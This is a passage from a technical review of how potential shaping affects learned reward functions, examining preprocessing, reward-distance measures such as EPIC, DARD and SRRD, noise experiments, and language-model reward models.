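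They also state a more general theorem, that a reward must depend on the state alone to keep the right optimal policies under all dynamics. The example supports this for rewards on states and actions, but the theorem can't be true of rewards that take the next state as an input, since Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged for those under any dynamics.

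Restricting the learned reward to depend only on state lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent trained with state-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for unrestricted AIRL and 1811.2 for the expert. The environment was the same in training and testing, so the restriction had no benefit to offset this loss. When the environment did change, state-only AIRL did much better than competing methods but still fell short of the true reward. A four-legged robot with two disabled legs scored 130.3 with the learned reward and 315.5 with the true one.

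In the grids, Jenner and Gleave used a table with a separate reward for each transition (s, a, s'). The guarantee for state-only rewards therefore does not apply, and the learned rewards could contain shaping for preprocessing to remove. If the grids were deterministic, the formula for f* implies that a fully trained AIRL reward should differ from the ground truth only by potential shaping, and preprocessing should recover a simple reward from it.

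### Preferences from a simulated judge

The other set of rewards came from Christiano and colleagues' method, with a program in place of the human judge. In Christiano and colleagues' own simulated runs, the program always chose the clip with the higher total true reward and declared a tie when the totals were equal. For mountain car, Jenner and Gleave deliberately introduced mistakes by having the program draw each answer at random with the logistic probability that the reward model assumes.

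Under the Goal reward, such a judge prefers a clip with one arrival to a clip with none 73% of the time. When neither clip contains an arrival, it chooses either one with equal probability. These mistakes are informative with unlimited data but add a lot of noise when data are limited.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the judge compares N pairs of ten-step clips, which together cover the 460 possible transitions of the 10×10 grid evenly. If most answers are close to a coin toss and nothing else constrains the table, the typical error in each entry is at least about

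√(2 × 460 / (10 × N)).

A thousand comparisons leave an error of about 0.3 on every transition, against a goal reward of 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 9,200 comparisons. Jenner and Gleave don't report how many they used.

These errors are probably not independent. An error that takes the form of potential shaping changes a clip's total mainly through the first and last states, because the terms in between nearly cancel. An irregular error of the same size adds up over all ten steps. Comparisons of clips therefore constrain shaping less tightly than other errors, so shaping should make up more of the squared error than the 22% calculated earlier for independent noise. Preprocessing can remove the shaping error.

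### Noisy grids

Jenner and Gleave preprocessed the learned rewards for both Goal and Path, with all four cost functions. The rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterwards. The goal tended to be somewhat more visible than before, but neither version was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards differed from the ground truth even more, and preprocessing didn't bring them close to it.

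The result for preferences roughly matches theory. If the noise were independent, removing all the shaping would shrink a typical noise value by only 12%, which is hard to see in a heatmap. Even if shaping made up half of the squared error, the typical value would fall by only 29%.

The AIRL result is more surprising because theory predicts that a fully trained AIRL reward in a deterministic grid has a simple equivalent. At least three things could have gone wrong.

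Rare actions are one possible cause. Suppose the expert takes an action in 1% of its visits to a cell, and the demonstrations contain 100 visits to that cell. The correct value of f is log 0.01, or −4.6. But there is a 37% chance that the action never appears, in which case the demonstrations alone would push f towards minus infinity. If it appears twice, the estimate is −3.9. Errors of this size can easily hide a goal reward of 1.

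The expert may also have been too good. Jenner and Gleave describe the demonstrations only as rollouts from an expert policy. If that expert always took the best action, f should be 0 for that action and minus infinity for all others. Such a reward doesn't show whether a wrong turn adds one step or twenty, and no potential can restore this information.

Finally, Fu and colleagues warn that an AIRL reward can "forget" the signal it gave to earlier policies, because the discriminator trains on the agent's recent behaviour. Once the agent stops making a mistake, the learned reward for that mistake may drift. To reduce the problem, they also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations. An AIRL reward can therefore guide the agent well throughout training, yet its final values can look wrong in a table.

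Jenner and Gleave don't separate these causes. They also don't report how an agent would behave under the learned rewards, although the optimal policy for a known grid of 100 cells is easy to compute. So it's hard to tell whether an unreadable heatmap came from a useless reward or from one that would still have led the agent to the goal.

### Two learned rewards for mountain car

For mountain car, Jenner and Gleave learned two rewards from simulated preferences. For the first, the simulated judge compared fragments by the ground-truth reward. For the second, it compared them by the ground truth shaped with a learned optimal value function. This shaping was meant to imitate people who reward progress.

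Plots of both rewards over five episodes were noisy before and after preprocessing, but preprocessing made them much simpler. Preprocessing helped most in the value-shaped case. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost, and the choice between the L1 and logarithmic versions made almost no difference.

The value-shaped model may have gained more because it had more shaping to remove. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes rewards shaped with the optimal value function as dense and less interpretable.

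That description fits a plot of all transitions, but not a plot of expert driving. Mountain car is deterministic, so with exact values as the potential, every step of an optimal drive earns 0, as in the corridor. The curve should therefore have been flat before preprocessing. It wasn't, so either the learned values were inexact, the expert was suboptimal, or the reward model had errors on these transitions. In the first two cases, the reward is still equivalent to the ground truth, and a potential can remove the irregularities. In the third, a potential can't in general remove the errors.

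The simulated human judge also makes the test easier for the method. Jenner and Gleave gave the judge a progress bonus that was exactly potential-based, but real people's bonuses may not take that form.

A simpler curve is weak evidence of learned shaping, because a flexible potential can flatten almost any reward along an expert's drive. As a control, one could preprocess the output of an untrained network, which has nothing to do with the task, and measure how much simpler its curve becomes. Only a larger improvement for the learned rewards would suggest that the search had found shaping the model had learned.

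### Is the remaining noise an error in the reward?

In mountain car, preprocessing turned shaped versions of the ground truth into simple, noise-free rewards. Jenner and Gleave argue that if the method can remove shaping, the noise it leaves in a learned reward is unlikely to be shaping, and the plot is likely "an accurate depiction of errors in the learned reward". They also suggest that reward learning algorithms often converge to models that differ significantly from what the user intended.

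The control experiment only partly supports this, because the randomly shaped reward contained no error but was still somewhat irregular after preprocessing. A potential that a network learned from data could well be closer to a random potential than to a linear one. The control also left out the most relevant potential, the value function that shaped one of the two learned rewards.

The search may also have stopped before it found the best potential. For the grids, one can check this without a search by subtracting the ground truth from the learned reward, then solving 100 linear equations for the potential whose shaping is closest to the difference in the least-squares sense. The part of the difference that this shaping doesn't account for is exactly the residual. This requires the ground truth, which Jenner and Gleave had. In mountain car the potential is a neural network, so no equally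 simple check exists.

Some of the noise may be on transitions that the data never covered. Demonstrations don't determine the reward on transitions the expert never takes, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for entropy-regularised experts in a fixed environment. A neural network fills these gaps by generalising from similar transitions, but a table can't, so any entry without training examples keeps its starting value. The heatmap shows these entries beside the learned ones, and the search weights both equally when choosing the potential.

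If many entries are of this kind, the heatmap reflects the coverage of the data more than what the algorithm converges to. These entries are still a concern because they can change what an optimal agent does. Suppose the entry for standing still in state 1 of the unshaped corridor happens to start at 0.3 and never changes. An optimal agent would then stand there forever for a return of 3, instead of walking to the goal for 0.81.

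The most important objection is that a real error need not change behaviour. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every transition of the Goal reward on the 10×10 grid, with γ at 0.99. No potential can remove most of this noise. Standing still in the best of the 100 cells will typically earn about 0.25 per step, or 25 in total.

- If the agent can stay at the goal and collect 1 at every step, the goal is worth about 100 on arrival and still about 83 from the opposite corner. The agent goes there, and the noise affects little more than its route.
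- If the goal pays 1 once and ends the episode, standing still in the best cell is worth far more than finishing. The agent never goes to the goal.

The two heatmaps could look almost the same. To tell whether the noise matters, a reader has to know how episodes end, and should preferably also compute the optimal policy.

A reward can pass an exact check of its optimal policy and still fail in training. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) compared three rewards with the same optimal policy on a deterministic 5×5 grid: an original reward, a version shaped to make learning easier, and a reward from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They trained agents with DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, for 50,000 steps and averaged the results over 500 runs. The agents learned fastest from the shaped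 reward and more slowly from the original. With the maximum-entropy reward, they got stuck in another state and failed to reach the goal.

The inference from residual to error is more convincing for the grids than for mountain car. In the grids, a search under an L1 cost can't get stuck, and a fully trained AIRL reward should leave no residual if the grid is deterministic, so large residuals most likely reflect errors or gaps in what the algorithm learned. The claim that reward learning "often" goes this wrong is harder to accept from two small grids and one control task.

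### Allowing more changes to the reward

If potentials can't remove the noise, one might let the search make other changes too. Jenner and Gleave consider this but note that, with a larger class of equivalent rewards, the simplified reward might no longer have the same optimal policies as the learned one when the dynamics change. They add that people rarely need a reward to work under all possible dynamics, so a larger class could be justified if the dynamics are known to satisfy certain constraints.

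The obvious candidate, S'-redistribution, would not help if the grid is deterministic, because it could then change only the rewards of impossible transitions, which the heatmaps don't show.

A much larger class would contain every reward with the same optimal policies in the given environment. Using it could remove all the harmless noise. But the search would then have to know the optimal policies, and it could choose a reward that just penalises every suboptimal action. That reward would only describe what the agent does in one environment, and people hoped to learn more than that by reading the reward. It would also hide any error that becomes harmful only in another environment, such as Michaud and colleagues' reward for missing goals.

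### Reading the potential instead of removing it

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or extended the preprocessing experiments on learned rewards. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites only Jenner and Gleave for turning a reward into a readable equivalent, and it lists interpreting reward models as a direction for future research. The closest recent work uses potentials for other purposes. For instance, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) imposes a normalisation during learning that selects one reward from each set of equivalent ones. This removes the ambiguity, but the selected reward is not necessarily the easiest to read.

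*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) takes the opposite approach to preprocessing and interprets the potential itself. The method alternates between training an agent with a shaped reward and fitting a simple formula to the agent's estimates of each state's value. The formula then becomes the potential for the next round. The linear version of the formula is a weighted sum of 19 features, and the quadratic version adds weights for pairs of features.

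Kim and colleagues tested VRAIL on Taxi-v3, a small gridworld in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off at a destination. In the linear version, the feature for having the passenger in the taxi had the largest weight. They interpret this as a subgoal that the method discovered. The quadratic version also gave high weights to many feature pairs that included this feature.

The weights are easy to read, and they show which states the agent has found valuable in this environment. They can't show what the reward function rewards, because a potential doesn't affect which policies are optimal. AIRL's h has the same meaning when the separation works, since it then equals V* plus a constant. A person could read h as a guide to where the expert is heading, but would still have to look at g to find out why.

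Comparing the weights also requires care. The number 19 matches five rows, five columns, five passenger positions and four destinations. If exactly one feature in each group is active at a time, adding 1 to all the row weights and subtracting 1 from all the column weights leaves the value of every state unchanged. The data can therefore show that having the passenger in the taxi is worth more than having the passenger wait at a stop, but not that it is worth more than being in a particular row.

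The evidence that VRAIL helps training is weak. The linear version converged in all 10 runs, the quadratic version in 9, and an ordinary DQN agent in 8. If the linear version and DQN were equally reliable, both of the failures in their 20 runs would still be in DQN runs about 24% of the time. The quadratic version reached an average reward of 5 somewhat sooner than DQN, after 660 epochs instead of 718, but the linear version took 736.

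Kim and colleagues also tried bonuses that were not potential-based. These worked in some runs and were unstable in others, which they suggest is probably because such bonuses change the agent's objective. VRAIL's potential changes from round to round, whereas the classical guarantee covers only a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

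*Beyond Pixels* (2026) applies a related idea to robots, learning a potential from demonstrations as a symbolic formula with adjustable numbers. A formula may be easier to check than a neural network, but it also describes progress towards a goal and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. VRAIL's experiments used Taxi-v3's built-in reward, without added noise or a learned reward model, so they don't show whether a readable potential would help find errors in a reward.

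## Measuring the effect of shaping and noise with reward distances

Jenner and Gleave could see that a preprocessed reward looked simpler or still looked noisy, but not how much simpler or how noisy. A reward distance measures how much two reward functions differ after removing their shaping, so rewards that differ only by potential shaping should have a distance of zero. With this measure, researchers can rank learning algorithms, or raise the noise step by step and record how the distance changes.

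Measuring a distance requires a second reward, which in a benchmark is the ground truth. When there is no ground truth, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests learning a substitute from a large data set, or measuring the distances among several learned models and trusting the largest cluster most, because different methods arrived at a similar result. Clusters are weak evidence if the models share their training data. For example, ten copies of Michaud and colleagues' CoinFlipGoal model would probably all reward missing goals and so lie close together. A distance also doesn't show which transitions differ, so an auditor who finds a large distance still has to go back to the plots.

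### How EPIC cancels a potential

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γE[r(s', A, S')] − E[r(s, A, S')] − γE[r(S, A, S')].

Here S, A and S' are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently, with S and S' from the same distribution. The second term is γ times the average reward for leaving s', the third subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and the last is the same for every transition.

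Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward for the transition from s to s' and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the changes cancel. The potential of s' cancels between the first two terms. The last term removes the potentials that the random next states contribute.

The corridor step from state 1 to state 2 gives a numerical example of the cancellation. The averages weight all four states equally and include jumps such as 1 → 4 and departures from the goal. Before shaping, a jump to the goal has a reward of 1 and a departure from it has a reward of 0.

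| Term for the step 1 → 2 | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | 0 | 1.2 |
| Plus 0.9 × average for leaving state 2 | 0.225 | 0.81 |
| Minus average for leaving state 1 | −0.25 | −1.9 |
| Minus 0.9 × average over all transitions | −0.169 | −0.304 |
| Canonical reward | −0.194 | −0.194 |

Unlike preprocessing, this needs no search for a potential. It needs only averages, so it works on any reward that a program can evaluate.

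The canonical form also limits how far one bad value can spread. Suppose the reward has an error of size λ on the transition from x to x' under action u. Gleave and colleagues prove that the correction added to the rewards then changes by at most

λ × (1 + γD(x)) × D(u) × D(x'),

where D(x), D(u) and D(x') are the probabilities of drawing that state, action and next state. On a 10×10 grid with five equally likely actions, an error of 1 shifts the correction by at most about 0.002. The error itself stays in place at nearly full size. This is good for detecting errors, but it also means that EPIC removes almost none of the independent noise on a full reward table, as the decomposition of rewards predicts.

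The last step compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

Perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives about 0.71, and perfect negative correlation gives 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. If a learned reward's errors are uncorrelated with the true canonical reward, a distance of 0.05 means that the errors are about a tenth as large as the variation in that reward, and a distance of 0.38 means that they are equally large.

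### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the true return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖r‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖r‖ is the L2 norm of the true reward, and K measures how much the coverage distribution underrepresents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If a policy makes a transition with probability 1 at some step but the coverage distribution gives it probability 1/8, K is at least 8.

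The bound shows that regret approaches zero as the distance does, provided the coverage is adequate, but it is too loose to be useful at realistic distances. The next table gives EPIC distances from the original corridor reward, calculated for this report with equal weight on the eight possible transitions.

| Change to the original reward | Optimal behaviour from state 1 | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
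| Shaping with minus the distance to the goal | Walks to the goal | 0 |
| 0.1 more for the step 1 → 2 | Walks to the goal | 0.05 |
| 0.2 more for the step 1 → 2 | Shuttles forever | 0.10 |
| 1 less for the step 2 → 1 | Walks to the goal | 0.36 |
| 0.2 more for every step | Never enters the goal | 0 |

For the distance of 0.10, the bound permits a regret of more than 40, although no agent in the corridor can lose more than 0.81. The penalty for stepping back produces by far the largest distance but does no harm, because the optimal agent never steps back. Gleave and colleagues point out that EPIC doesn't bound regret from below. They add that no distance could do so in every environment, since in some environments actions don't affect what happens next.

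The last row is more worrying, because a distance of zero should mean equivalence. The proofs assume that the process never ends, but episodes in the corridor end, so adding a constant to every step's reward isn't shaping there. The fix is to treat the finished episode as a state that leads only to itself with a reward of 0, and to include that transition in the coverage. The distance then rises to 0.14.

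The noisy grid from the last section also shows that reward distances can mislead when rewards are sparse. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reward for every transition moves the Goal reward a distance of about 0.43 from the original if the agent can stay at the goal, and about 0.47 if reaching the goal ends the episode. These distances are similar, but the noise barely matters in the first case and ruins the task in the second. In both cases, nearly all the transitions have a true reward of 0, so the noise on them dominates the correlation.

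### Equivalent rewards in PointMass

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards. On a 3×3 grid, it gave a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version that looked different. It gave 0.27 between two rewards called Path and Cliff. These share an optimal policy when the floor isn't slippery, so training an agent on a dry floor would not have revealed the difference between them. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid a penalty of 4.

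PointMass is a continuous task in which the agent accelerates left or right on a line to reach the origin. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and the dense reward adds a shaping term based on the change in distance. Both have a version with a penalty for strong acceleration. Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines of their own:

- Episode Return Correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole episodes. Shaping drops out only if all episodes start in the same state, or at least in states with the same potential.
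- Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches for the reward equivalent to the first one that lies closest to the second, then normalises the result. It finds the potential by gradient descent on a neural network.

The EPIC distances for the equivalent pairs were below 0.001. For one such pair, the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56. ERC failed because the episodes started in random places with different potentials.

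NPEC's failure also matters for preprocessing, because Jenner and Gleave search for a potential in much the same way. In PointMass, NPEC's search ended far from the exact solution, even though one existed. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, NPEC often produced distances above 1, its theoretical maximum. NPEC also has to find the right scale and minimises a different objective, so preprocessing may not fail in the same way. But NPEC's errors make it more plausible that some of the irregularity in the mountain car plots was shaping that preprocessing had missed.

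EPIC is also fast. With a reduced number of samples, it made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. Comparing the rewards by training agents on them would have taken over four hours, even with only three runs per reward.

### Learned rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues studied learned rewards in PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They trained four reward models on synthetic data: one by regression on the true rewards, one from preferences, and two by AIRL. One AIRL reward depended only on the state and the other on the state and the action. They wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand.

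They measured each reward's distance from the ground truth under coverage distributions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained new agents on each reward, with nine runs per maze, in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. They computed returns with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

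| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
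| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates the good learned rewards from the bad ones, but it predicts much less about how the two good ones compare. In the test maze, agents did better with the preference reward than with the ground truth, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Two good models and two bad ones are weak evidence that a distance is predictive, though Gleave and colleagues also found that distance and regret moved closely together as the models trained.

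The preference model did far better here than the preference rewards in Jenner and Gleave's grids, which were noisy even after preprocessing. This is probably because the PointMaze model had more data and, unlike a table, could generalise between nearby positions. It trained on 5 million time steps in clips of five steps, enough for 500,000 comparisons. The noisy heatmaps may therefore be due more to tables with too little data than to a general defect of preference learning.

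The two studies agree on AIRL, but the distances can also be converted to correlations with the true reward, which the heatmaps couldn't provide. The state-only reward has a correlation of about 0.35 under random coverage. If its errors were independent noise, they would have to be 2.7 times as large as the variation in the true reward. The state-action reward has a negative correlation, about −0.2 under random coverage and −0.6 under mixed coverage. Independent noise can't produce a negative correlation on average, so this error shouldn't be described as noise.

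AIRL's own agents, which trained alongside the rewards, had returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. New agents trained on the finished rewards had returns of about −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own agents take but fail on those an untrained agent takes. This fits Fu and colleagues' warning that an AIRL reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies.

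Some of the state-action model's distance might still be shaping. This model doesn't take the next state as an input, so it can encode a potential only through the action and the dynamics, as in Fu and colleagues' example with three states. EPIC doesn't cancel shaping in that form. In a deterministic environment, what remains in the canonical reward, apart from a constant, is

γ² × (average potential one random action after s') − γ × (average potential one random action after s).

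If single actions move the agent only a little, this is almost the whole shaping term. Counting it makes sense if the dynamics might change, but encoded shaping can't explain the poor returns in the original maze, where the dynamics hadn't changed.

### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage as a case where distances of this kind fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does, so an agent trained on it goes to the wrong place.

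A random policy rarely visits that spot, and the expert almost never does. Mirage's distance under random coverage is therefore half that of the regression model, whose agents did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Under expert coverage, Mirage's distance is 0.00005. Only the mixture both gets around the wall and strays from the goal often enough to reveal the difference. Jenner and Gleave's mountain car plots were also weakest on an expert's transitions.

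Gleave and colleagues also tested deliberately poor coverage. Confining the random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal raised the regression model's distance from 0.036 to 0.705, the distance expected between two unrelated rewards. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors dominate the correlation. They report that EPIC's ranking of the learned models changed under only one of four odd distributions, but their figures show changes under two, the tiny square and a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The second swaps the order of the AIRL models.

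An auditor could choose coverage that includes the mirage if they knew where it was, but they usually don't. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and note that no black-box method, including training an agent, can detect anything about transitions it doesn't visit.

### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen, such as the jump from state 1 to state 4. This makes the distance valid for any dynamics, as long as the rewards for those transitions are meaningful, but learned rewards for them usually aren't. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble this, so the model's reward for it is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages that reward into the canonical form of ordinary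 transitions.

Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γE[r(s', A, S'')] − E[r(s, A, S')] − γE[r(S', A, S'')].

S' is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. Potentials still cancel exactly. Only the last term can contain impossible transitions, because it pairs successors of s with successors of s'. For the corridor step 1 → 2, it may include the reward for a jump from 1 to 3. Such jumps are short, so the learned reward is less likely to be far off.

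Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on learned rewards in a navigation task with several agents and on a simulated robot arm. They report that it predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the baselines. DARD needs a model of the dynamics, and it suits only uses in which those dynamics will stay roughly the same. It avoids unreliable rewards, but it also averages over fewer transitions than EPIC, so it removes less of the noise in the reliable ones. In a deterministic grid with five actions, DARD's average for leaving a state covers five rewards, while EPIC's covers 500. One bad value can therefore shift a neighbour's canonical reward by about a fifth of that value's size under DARD, compared with a five-hundredth under EPIC.

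The STARC distances of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues supply the missing lower bound. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) explain in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that these distances bound worst-case regret from both sides, so a large distance implies high worst-case regret. The best variants tracked worst-case regret slightly more closely than EPIC and DARD did. These variants use value functions, which give the expected return from each state under a fixed policy. Shaping lowers each value by the state's potential, so adding γV(s') − V(s) to the reward removes the shaping. Because the values are computed from the real dynamics, this also works for shaping that a model has encoded through the action. But computing value functions takes far longer than taking averages, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that reward distances were meant to avoid such computation.

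Nyanhongo and colleagues' distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), deals with missing data. Often the only information about a reward is a list of transitions with their values. On a 10×10 grid, an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more combinations that EPIC averages over. These gaps leave some of the shaping in place. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated a reward of 1 on every transition among eight states and shaped it with random potentials of up to 20. The canonical reward of a given transition should always be the same, and with complete data it was. Under EPIC, its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

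SRRD's canonical form has eight terms instead of four. It draws next states from the observed transitions, as DARD does with its model, but keeps one average over the whole sample. The additional terms cancel the potentials this combination would leave. Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper limits on the leftover shaping relative to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The comparison somewhat favors SRRD, because they divide the leftover shaping by an upper limit on the canonical reward's size, and that limit grows with the number of terms.

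Their tests on 20×20 grids used data from between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy, with shaping terms one to five times as large as the rewards. SRRD approached the correct distance of zero with the least data. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did little better than correlating the shaped rewards directly.

SRRD doesn't fully remove the effect of shaping from learned rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues took one AIRL reward on a 15×15 grid, shaped it in different ways and compared the results. The correct distance is zero, but SRRD gave about 0.58 even with every feasible transition in the sample, and EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the 0.58 as a benchmark for smaller samples, but it also measures how much shaping SRRD leaves behind. The state-only AIRL reward in PointMaze had almost the same distance, 0.572, because the reward was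 bad. The reward models there could supply a value for any transition, and the agents' returns confirmed that the reward was bad. Without such checks, a distance of 0.58 doesn't show whether a reward is useless or equivalent to the one it's compared with.

In their last experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues tried to identify which agent had produced a reward by finding the most similar rewards among those of known agents. They did this in seven domains, from gridworlds to hospital records. Removing shaping from learned rewards seems to help modestly. Across the 21 combinations of a domain and an inverse reinforcement learning method, SRRD was more accurate than direct comparison by a median of about 4 percentage points, and EPIC by about 2. SRRD's median gain was about 7 points for hand-designed rewards, which they had deliberately shaped in three of the domains.

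### Three levels of noise

Nyanhongo and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Jenner and Gleave left out, with noise at graded levels. On a 20×20 grid, they generated a reward from powers of the coordinates with random coefficients, and an equivalent shaped version. They sampled both with a random policy and added uniform random noise:

- none
- mild, up to the size of the largest shaped reward in either direction
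- high, up to five times that size

They then computed SRRD, DARD, EPIC and the direct correlation distance. Without noise, SRRD came closest to zero, followed by DARD, EPIC and the direct correlation distance. With mild noise, the order was the same but the differences were smaller. With high noise, all four performed almost identically, so removing the shaping no longer gave any advantage.

The high noise level leaves hardly any room for a different result, because it obscures the reward whether or not any shaping remains. If we generously assume that the unshaped reward varies as much as the mild noise does, a method that removed the shaping perfectly and left the noise alone would give a distance of about 0.38 under mild noise and 0.63 under high noise. With independent noise on both samples, the distances would be 0.50 and 0.69. Two unrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71.

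Nyanhongo and colleagues conclude that the distances become ineffective as rewards depart from potential shaping. This assumes that the correct distance is still zero, but noise five times as large as the largest reward almost certainly changes the optimal policy, so the distance should be large. The test shows that the advantage of removing shaping disappears when noise dominates, as expected from theory. It can't show whether the distances separate harmless noise from harmful noise, because nobody computed the optimal policies. Testing noise at 1%, 5% and 20% of the largest reward, and reporting the regret at each level, would be much more informative.

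### Noise in six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, added noise to the training labels instead of the finished reward. They simulated six kinds of feedback from the ground truth: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of given behaviour, numerical scores for clusters of similar situations, and comparisons between such clusters. They call the last two descriptive feedback. Each data set had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters.

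To keep the noise comparable across kinds of feedback, they tied it to the scale of each. At noise level β, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 10β points to the ratings. They derived comparisons from perturbed rewards, so wrong answers were most common when two clips had nearly equal rewards. For demonstrations, they perturbed the recorded states and actions.

They then correlated each learned reward with the ground truth on separate data. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the correlation generally fell as noise increased. It fell most for ratings and comparisons, and less for descriptive feedback. For demonstrations, it was low from the start and fell little.

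The correlation was a poor predictor of how well agents performed. Agents trained on demonstration-based rewards came close to the expert on Humanoid despite low correlations, while agents on Ant performed disappointingly despite a high correlation. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the agents' performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the model from concentrating on nearly identical pairs.

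Uncorrected shaping could explain the Humanoid result, because Metz and colleagues correlated the learned rewards without first converting them to a canonical form. If a reward contained shaping terms that had twice the standard deviation of the true reward and were uncorrelated with it, its correlation with the true reward would fall to 0.45, but the best policy would stay the same. One would also expect shaping in rewards learned from demonstrations. A model trained to score the expert's behaviour above random behaviour can do so without reproducing the true reward of each step, and may instead reward steps by how good they are compared with the alternatives. In a deterministic environment, such a reward is close to the true reward shaped with its optimal values, which is the form a fully trained AIRL reward takes.

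Shaping can't explain the result on Ant, because a high correlation limits how large the shaping terms can be. One possible cause is a constant offset in the reward, which correlation ignores. In Ant, a fall ends the episode, so a reward that is slightly too low at every step can make falling attractive. The agents may also have exploited small errors or visited states that the validation data didn't cover, or the training itself may have gone badly.

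Shaping doesn't fully explain the effect of label noise either, because noisy labels have no particular tendency to produce shaping. But comparisons of clips constrain shaping less tightly than they constrain other errors, so some of the error that noise adds is probably shaping, and the falling correlations may overstate the damage from noise.

Repeating the analysis with EPIC wouldn't show whether shaping caused the low scores, because these reward models take only the state and action as inputs, and EPIC doesn't remove shaping encoded in rewards of that form. The easiest test would be to correlate the discounted returns of long episodes instead of single rewards. Each episode on these robots starts from nearly the same position, so the shaping would mostly cancel, as it does in ERC. If the demonstration-based rewards for Humanoid then correlated well with the ground truth, shaping would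 probably explain their low scores.

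## Evidence from the reward models used to train language models

Metz and colleagues generated their feedback from a ground-truth reward, so they could check every learned reward against it. Nobody has written down the true reward for a chatbot. Developers apply preference learning to pairs of answers to the same prompt to train a reward model, which gives each whole answer y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

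Nobody can plot the reward for every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens. Human labels are a weak substitute for a ground truth, since they record which of two answers people preferred but not why. The reward model also gives a single score to the whole answer, which doesn't show how much each sentence contributed.

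### An offset for every prompt

Developers fit the reward model with the same logistic formula as for video clips, so the predicted preference between two answers to one prompt depends only on the difference in their scores, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding a number c(x) to the scores of all answers to the prompt x leaves this difference unchanged, so the training data remain equally likely. For example, scores of 3 and 2 for two answers to a cooking question fit the data as well as scores of 103 and 102. The difference between the scores of two answers to one prompt is therefore meaningful, but the data give no basis for comparing a recipe that scores 3 with tax advice that scores 8.

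This per-prompt offset is the simplest form of potential shaping. If the prompt is the start state and the finished answer is a terminal state, the offset is the usual −Φ(s₀). The preference data can't determine the offset, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. It does no harm in training, because the language model doesn't choose its prompts.

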